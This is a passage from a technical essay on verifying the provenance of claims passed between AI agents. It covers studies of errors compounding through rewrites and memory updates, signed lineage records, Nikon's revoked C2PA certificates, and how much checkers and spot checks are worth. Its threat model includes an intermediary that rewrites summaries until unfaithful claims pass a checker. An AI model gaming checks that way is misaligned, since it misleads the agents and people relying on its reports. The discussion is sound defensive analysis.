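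The range is much narrower for the mixed chain. Its rates were 100%, 100%, 99.67%, 64.60% and 99.93%, so between 64.2% and 64.6% of chains were intact throughout. A reader who saw only the last rate could think that nearly every claim had kept its lineage, when more than a third had failed at Mistral. Cao and Dou warn against reading the last rate this way and recommend that future work test complete chains. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete chain of provenance.

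The combined check also treats harmless and dangerous failures alike. A program can easily detect invalid JSON and ask the agent to try again. If the agent returns valid JSON that names the wrong source, the next agent gets no sign of the error.

### Agents that can see earlier versions

Later agents sometimes correct mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

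The researchers then followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4% and worsened 7.3%. They deleted or overcorrected another 15.2%, which helps explain how both scores could fall. Deleting a doubtful claim can make an answer look more reliable, but an agent can also delete a useful caveat, such as the one about the 12 untested pumps.

Unlike the agents in Cao and Dou's plain-text chains, each of these agents received the original prompt and every earlier answer, so it could detect changes made by earlier agents. The models were also much larger than those in Cao and Dou's chains.

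Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models. Jamshidi and colleagues report average scores for each model that exactly match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. LLaMA may have been the better model for this task. But the researchers also tried six different orders, and the chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, better than its average of 0.418 when it went first. Seeing the earlier answers therefore seems to have helped, even if the main result overstates the benefit.

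### Longer documents and more rewrites

Inspection reports are usually longer than a single claim or a short answer. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields, most a few thousand tokens long. They chose edits that a model could undo. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files in a new session. A program compared the result with the original, so nobody had to judge it by hand.

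After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. All three had scored at least 94% after the first round trip, so a short test would have shown little of this loss. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after ten, GPT 5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

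Length made the damage worse. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000.

The models often completed several round trips with little damage and then lost a large part of the document at once. Drops of at least ten percentage points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A text that has survived three rewrites intact may still be damaged in a fourth, so an operator needs to check every step.

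These edits should have preserved everything, so the percentages don't measure how often summaries are unfaithful. They may also soon be out of date, since GPT 4o scored only 14.7% and GPT 5.4 came out 16 months later.

### Agents that rewrite their own notes

A single agent can also create a chain of rewrites by repeatedly rewriting its own notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks often has it summarize its history in a shorter memory. Later steps may rely on that memory without going back to the history.

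Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured how often these rewrites changed the certainty of an event, for example from planned to completed. With Gemma-4-31B as the writer, the share of memories with such a change rose from 15.8% when the model first extracted them to 78.1% by the fourth round. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. Errors about when something happened increased almost as much. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so they don't attribute the whole increase to rewriting.

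In one example, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, and a separate passage described her friends and contacts as supportive. The memory recorded that she was actively building the academy and that they supported this effort. Both original facts were easy to trace, but neither established the memory's claims.

Liu and Zhao also found that lineage can be too short. They examined 400 memories from two collections, and the passages the writing model cited were insufficient to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. A search of the earlier history found enough support for about 60% of those, so an agent that checked only the citations would have rejected many accurate memories. About a fifth of all the memories still lacked support after the search. Language models made most of these judgments, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96.0% of the judgments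 in it.

Some commercial memory software removes expressions of doubt at the first rewrite. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two such products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks that an employee had become an administrator. Both stored this as fact every time, while a system that kept each message word for word never did. Kwon then tested agents that decided whether to grant access based on such a false memory. Labelling the memory "unverified" made no difference for two of the five models and reduced wrong decisions by varying amounts for the others. Kwon constructed these scenarios, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the results show that a label can survive and still have no effect.

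*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that repeatedly rewriting a memory drops useful details and adds rules the experience doesn't justify. In one test, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles without any memory, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used a memory it kept updating.

### Lineage copied by agents or carried by software

In Cao and Dou's experiment, the agents had to copy the lineage themselves. *H-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory, similarly has a model combine older notes and list the identifiers of at least two source events for each new note. As with CAMS's identifiers, a program can check that the events exist, but not that they are the right ones.

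The software around the agents can carry the lineage instead. It gives an agent the claims with short identifiers, keeps the full records where the agent can't change them, and reattaches them to the agent's output. Because the agent never writes the sources or the history, it can't misspell one or lose part of the other. If the software also signs the records, as in AEX, a receiving agent can detect later changes. This design would prevent most of the copying failures that Cao and Dou measured.

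*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that protects the original material in a similar way. The agent rewrites its notes as it learns, but the recorded history doesn't change, so the agent can return to it and revise an earlier conclusion.

Protecting a claim's source record against changes doesn't ensure that the record still matches the claim. Wang and colleagues treat how a record came about and how well it is protected against changes as separate attributes. If three agents reword a sentence from source A while the software carries its record unchanged, the record will still point to A, even though A may no longer support the sentence.

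| Step | Sentence | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | "Two of the 14 pumps leaked, both above 6 bar." | A, first sentence |
| Agent 1 | "Two pumps leaked in high-pressure tests." | A, first sentence |
| Agent 2 | "Two pumps leaked in tests." | A, first sentence |
| Agent 3 | "Two pumps leak." | A, first sentence |

The record is accurate at every step, because each version derives from that sentence. Each agent changed so little that a checker comparing its output only with the previous version might pass all three, yet the final version omits the pressure. If a reviewer had marked Agent 1's sentence "supported", the software would have carried that status to Agent 3's sentence, which nobody had checked.

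When an agent merges several claims into one, such as "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure", the software has to decide which records to attach. It can attach everything the agent received, which omits nothing but leaves the reader with a lot to search. Or it can ask the agent which claims it used, as CAMS does, but the agent may name the wrong ones.

Merged claims are also hard to check. In Liu and Zhao's controlled tests, some false memories combined plausible facts from different passages. A Qwen checker caught only 8.6% of these when it judged each memory as a whole, and 11.4% when it judged each part and each connection separately.

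Software can at least repeat the check whenever an agent rewrites its notes. The system in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) splits each new summary into entries and retrieves relevant results from the agent's earlier work. A model then judges whether each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary. The software deletes entries that contain only the agent's plans, decisions or interpretations, which the agent could later mistake for facts. But because an entry can pass by repeating information from the previous summary, an error in one summary could pass every later check.

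The pump chain suggests a stricter rule. The software could tie each support status to the digest of the exact sentence that someone checked. If an agent changed the sentence, the status would lapse until a checker compared the new wording with source A, not with the previous agent's version. The software could also send the original passage with every rewrite, so that the agent ordering parts would see "both above 6 bar" next to "Two pumps leak". Sending the passage makes the input longer and isn't possible if the report is confidential.

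## What a receiving agent can conclude when the lineage may be false

Software that passes along a claim's lineage in a way that bypasses the agents still has an operator, who may carelessly give it the wrong file. An operator that profits from a reassuring summary can also record a nonexistent source or a review that never happened, and sign the record with a genuine key. The receiving agent then has to decide how much to believe when an intermediary, meaning any agent or company between the sources and the receiver, may have supplied a false history.

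### Which remedy exposes which failure

| Failure | Source annotations | Proof of the process | Sign-off | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source: nobody wrote the inspection report | Expose it if the receiver looks for the report outside the intermediary's own servers | Exposes it only if the attested program checks the inspectors' signature | Exposes it if the reviewer got the report from the inspectors | The inspectors' public key, or direct contact with them |
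| Real source that does not support the claim | Expose it if whoever reads the passage notices | Exposes it only if the process includes a support checker that notices | Exposes it if the reviewer notices | The source, or a checker or reviewer with access to it |
| Omitted source: the agent used a sales brochure and left it off the list | Don't expose it, but a claim may have no supporting passage | Exposes it if the proof covers every input | Exposes it only if the reviewer saw what the agent received | A record of the complete input, not just the list of sources |
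| Undeclared model or step | Don't expose it | Exposes it if the proof covers that model or step | Exposes it only if the reviewer audited the process | The published code or a commitment to the model's weights, and a signer or chip maker to trust |
| Review that never happened | Don't expose it, but let the receiver make the comparison itself | Exposes it if the reviewer is a program, but not if the reviewer is a person | Doesn't expose it until someone questions the reviewer | The reviewer's public key, and answers from the reviewer or a log of the documents opened |

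The items in the last column are useful only if the intermediary can't forge them. A rewriting agent that supplies the inspection report, the inspectors' public key and the reviewer's phone number can invent all three so that they agree. Guan acknowledges this limit in AEX, the system of signed receipts for model APIs. If the issuer of an attestation is malicious, the attestation proves only that the issuer signed it. Finding a valid key at the issuer's web address isn't a reason to trust the issuer.

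An intermediary may also omit the evidence that a receiving agent would check. AEX lets the client mark an attestation as required, and a service that can't provide one is then supposed to return an error instead of an ordinary answer. A receiving agent can apply the same rule to summaries.

None of the three remedies would reveal a second inspection report that the agent never loaded. The receiving agent, or a reviewer, would have to learn from another source that the report exists.

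### Nikon's revoked certificates

An honest signer can still sign a false history. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera attach signed C2PA manifests to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organizations and at creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

A week later Adam Horshack, a photographer with two of these cameras, found that one of them would sign a picture it hadn't taken. According to his account in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), the camera's multiple-exposure feature can blend a new exposure with an image already on the memory card. He used an image from his other camera, which had no certificate, and the first camera signed the result.

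Horshack hadn't broken the cryptography, as he pointed out. The key was genuine and nobody had changed the file after the camera signed it. But the implied history was false, because the camera hadn't captured that scene. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, which he presents in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

The flaw became public because a customer experimented with his own cameras and published what he found. The validation software had accepted his image. Someone who wanted to pass off fakes could have found the same flaw and kept it secret.

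Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported the next day. Later that month, Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. It wrote that the credentials on their images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance."

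PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that revoking the certificates only partly fixed the problem. When Horshack forced a validation tool to check for revocation, it rejected his images. But the available tools didn't check by default, so most people who tested the pug picture would still have seen a valid signature. A camera also kept its certificate, and could go on signing, until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one tool to make it check for revocation by default.

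The problem with the tools continued after the news broke. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) shows an AI image signed by a Z6III that one C2PA-conforming validator reported as valid and another as invalid, neither mentioning the revocation. The paper dates this example to November 2025, although Horshack's images were already failing forced revocation checks in September. C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because querying an authority about a certificate reveals which signer's file someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues would let validators use published lists of revoked certificates, which they consider better for privacy but C2PA forbids. They also say that C2PA certifies validators as conforming without a technical review.

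Nikon couldn't tell which signed images were false, so its revocation also removed the proof from honest photographers' genuine images. The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* doesn't list the service among the changes in the camera's firmware 2.01.

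A summarizing program could fail in the same way. Suppose it signs the statement "summarized from the inspection report" whenever it finds a file with the right name in a folder, without checking the inspectors' signature. Anyone who can put a file in that folder can then get a genuine signature on a false lineage, even if the program's operator is honest.

### What two checks are worth together

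A receiving agent often has several pieces of weak evidence, such as two support checkers both passing a claim. The rates below are invented for illustration because real rates vary widely with the kind of text and error.

Suppose 90% of an agent's claims are faithful, and a support checker passes 95% of faithful claims and 30% of unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it passes 855 of the 900 faithful ones and 30 of the 100 unfaithful ones. The probability that a passed claim is faithful is

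855 / (855 + 30) ≈ 0.966.

The operator now adds a second checker with the same error rates. The benefit depends on whether the two checkers make mistakes on the same claims.

| Second checker | Faithful claims that pass both | Unfaithful claims that pass both | Probability that a claim passing both is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 812 | 9 | 0.989 |
| Repeats the first one's verdict on a random half of the claims and judges the rest independently | 834 | about 20 | 0.977 |
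| Shares every error with the first | 855 | 30 | 0.966 |

In the last case, the second checker's pass adds nothing because it could be predicted from the first verdict. An operator can find out which row is closest by giving the second checker unfaithful claims that the first one passed. An independent checker with these error rates would pass about 30% of them, while one that shares every error would pass them all.

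Two checkers can make the same error even if they use unrelated models. If both read the same forged inspection report, both can correctly find that it supports a false claim about the pumps. A second checker protects against forgery only if it gets the report by a different route or verifies the inspectors' signature.

These probabilities apply to single claims. If a summary contains ten claims and all passed one checker, the chance that every claim is faithful is about 0.966^10, or 71%, assuming the errors are independent. With two independent checkers, the chance rises to about 90%.

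#### What an attestation adds

An attestation shows only that the check was run. If the receiving agent already knows that the checker ran and passed the claim, the probability stays at 0.966 with or without an attestation.

The attestation helps when the agent has only the operator's word for the result. Suppose a quarter of operators skip the check and report a pass for every claim. A reported pass then means less, and the probability that the claim is faithful is

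0.9 × (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25) / [0.9 × (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25) + 0.1 × (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25)] ≈ 0.948.

A valid attestation rules out the skipped checks and brings the figure back to 0.966. More signatures on the same verdict, for example from a gateway and a cloud company, can't raise it further, because the checker still judged the claim only once.

#### When the intermediary chooses what to send

The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are accidental, which is reasonable for a careless intermediary. A dishonest one can keep rewriting, like the operator that tried ten versions of a summary, until every unfaithful claim passes. All 100 then get through along with the 855 faithful ones, and the probability that a passed claim is faithful drops to 855 / 955, or about 0.895, slightly below the 0.9 the receiving agent started with. The agent can reduce this risk by running a checker that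 the intermediary can't try out beforehand.

The starting figure of 90% also needs a basis, such as earlier comparisons of the agent's summaries with their sources. If the receiving agent knows nothing about an intermediary and assumes that only half its claims are faithful, a pass from the same checker raises the probability that a claim is faithful to only 0.76.

### Spot checks

Suppose a longer summary contains 40 claims, 2 of them unfaithful, and the receiving agent compares 10 claims with their sources. It misses both bad claims only if both are among the 30 it didn't check. The chance of that is

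(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.558,

so the agent finds at least one bad claim 44% of the time. Checking 20 claims would raise this to 76%, and the agent would have to check 31 of the 40 to be at least 95% sure. A spot check that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a particular summary is sound.

The figures also depend on the checker recognizing every bad claim it examines. If it recognizes only 70% of them, checking 10 claims exposes a problem 32% of the time.

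A receiver learns more from spot checks about the intermediary than about any one summary. If each summary an intermediary sends has 2 bad claims out of 40, and the receiver checks 10 claims in each, the receiver has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad claim after five summaries.

Spot checks by customers can also make it worthwhile for the operator to check its own work. In the earlier made-up example, a $2 check paid for itself only if customers discovered more than 20% of the errors. If every customer compares 10 randomly chosen claims out of 40 with their sources and recognizes any error among them, a single bad claim has a 25% chance of being discovered. Skipping the check then costs the operator $2.50 per summary on average, more than the $2 check.

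The receiving agent should randomly choose which claims to check, and only after the intermediary has signed the summary. Otherwise the intermediary could take care with the claims it expects the agent to check and neglect the rest. The agent also needs to check any claim it is about to act on, whether or not that claim is in the sample.

To find missing conditions, the agent has to draw a second sample, of facts from the sources, and look for them in the summary.

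### A decision procedure by stakes

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. In the illustration above, a claim that passed one checker has about a 3.4% chance of being unfaithful. If the agent can pay someone $50 to compare the claim with its source and settle the question, the comparison is worth buying when the expected loss from acting on the claim unchecked is more than $50. That expected loss is about $3.40 if an unfaithful claim would lose the agent $100, and about $340 if it would lose $10,000. The break-even point is a loss of about $1,475.

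An operator could turn this into a procedure like the following.

1. **Check the signatures.** The agent verifies the signatures and digests, and whether anyone has revoked the keys, using keys that its operator approved in advance. If a check fails, it ignores the lineage and treats the text as anonymous. If it can't complete a check, for example because the revocation service is down, it treats the signer as unknown for the time being.
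2. **Find the claims that matter.** It picks out the claims that its next action depends on, and estimates the loss if they are wrong.
3. **Accept.** If a mistake would be cheap and easy to reverse, the agent accepts claims that passed a support checker. Adding two pumps to next month's inspection round is an example.
4. **Sample.** If a mistake would cost a moderate amount, as when ordering spare seals, the agent compares the important claims and a random sample of the rest with their sources. If it finds a bad claim, it goes on to step 5.
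5. **Fetch the sources.** If a mistake could injure someone or do lasting damage, the agent obtains the documents from their authors. It checks every relevant claim, and searches the documents for conditions that the summary leaves out.
6. **Demand a sign-off.** If the sources are confidential, or too long for the agent to check, it asks for a sign-off from a reviewer who got them independently of the intermediary. The reviewer's promise to pay should be in proportion to the possible loss.
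7. **Treat the text as the intermediary's unsupported word.** If the agent can get neither the sources nor a sign-off, it may use the summary to decide what to ask, but not as grounds for the action.

Setting the plant's working pressure belongs in step 5. If the owner won't release the inspection report, the agent moves to step 6, where a careful reviewer would report that nobody tested 12 of the pumps at 5 bar. Without a reviewer, the agent knows only that another agent called the pumps safe, and it should leave the choice of pressure to the plant's operator.

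Leaving the pressure alone can be the riskier choice. Suppose the pumps are running at 7 bar and an unsupported message says that two of them leak above 6. Lowering the pressure on a false warning would reduce output for an hour, but ignoring a true one could get someone hurt. The agent can reasonably lower the pressure first and ask for the report afterwards, so a warning may need less evidence than a reassurance. A dishonest sender could exploit this rule to slow the plant down repeatedly, so the operator should limit how often an unsupported warning can trigger the change before a person looks into it.

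### Reputation, revocation and liability

A plant that receives thousands of summaries a day can't fetch the sources for all of them, so it has to rely partly on what it knows about the intermediary and on what happens if the intermediary gets something wrong.

#### Reputation

C2PA signatures are meant to be used together with reputation. A signature lets readers confirm that a file came from a publisher they know, but it may be of little use if they don't know the signer. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend connecting C2PA to reputation services. Receivers of summaries could also pool their spot checks. If 30 plants each check 10 claims from the same agent, together they have 300 results. They would need to publish the claims and passages along with the verdicts, so that others can repeat the checks and an operator can't improve its score by inventing customers.

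An operator with a bad record can start again under a new key, so a receiving agent should treat a new key as a stranger's. Certificates that name a company, like those C2PA (2025) relies on, make starting again harder, because a company can't change its name as easily as its key. C2PA is also defining security levels for certificates, based for example on how secure the signing product is. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a risk of misplaced trust here, since there is no guidance yet on how these levels should affect what readers see. A high level would suggest that a key is hard to misuse, but wouldn't measure how faithfully its owner summarizes.

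Reputation protects best against lies that would earn the operator little. Suppose an operator earns $1 on each summary and expects to sell the plant 10,000 more. Losing the plant's business would cost it $10,000, which may be enough to keep it honest about routine matters, but not if a pump manufacturer offers it $200,000 for one false summary. A long record of faithful summaries about spare seals is therefore limited evidence that a summary deciding a large contract is faithful.

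#### Revocation

Revocation stops people from relying on a bad key in future if they check for it. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that removing a certificate from its publication point isn't enough, because many users keep their own copies and need a way to learn that it is no longer trustworthy. A receiving agent should therefore check a key again when it acts on a summary, which may be weeks after the summary arrived. If the key is revoked after the agent has acted, the revocation can't prevent the mistake.

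Nikon's case also shows the disadvantage of revoking a key that has signed many files. An older C2PA security document says trusted time-stamps can be used to limit a revocation to some of a key's signatures. That wouldn't have helped Nikon, because the flaw existed from launch. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can replace a file's time-stamp without detection, so a forger might make a late signature look early.

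An operator could withdraw a single summary by publishing its digest, without revoking its signing key. Lineage makes such a withdrawal more useful. If the maintenance plan lists the pump summary's digest among its sources, an agent holding the plan can discover that this source has been withdrawn, even if the agent never saw the summary.

#### Liability

Liability gives an intermediary a reason to be careful about summaries that nobody checks in advance, provided that someone discovers the error while the intermediary can still pay. This can deter carelessness in a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but a dishonest company may have closed by the time an error causes harm, such as a pump failure.

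The receiver can also learn something from the price of a guarantee before it acts. If an operator believes its summary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss, the expected cost of covering that loss is $2,000, so it should be willing to do so for somewhat more than that. An operator that asks for $100,000, or refuses at any price, may be too small to take the risk or may have less confidence in the summary than it claims. Either way, the plant would bear the loss itself, and can compare that risk with the price of sending an engineer to read the inspection report.
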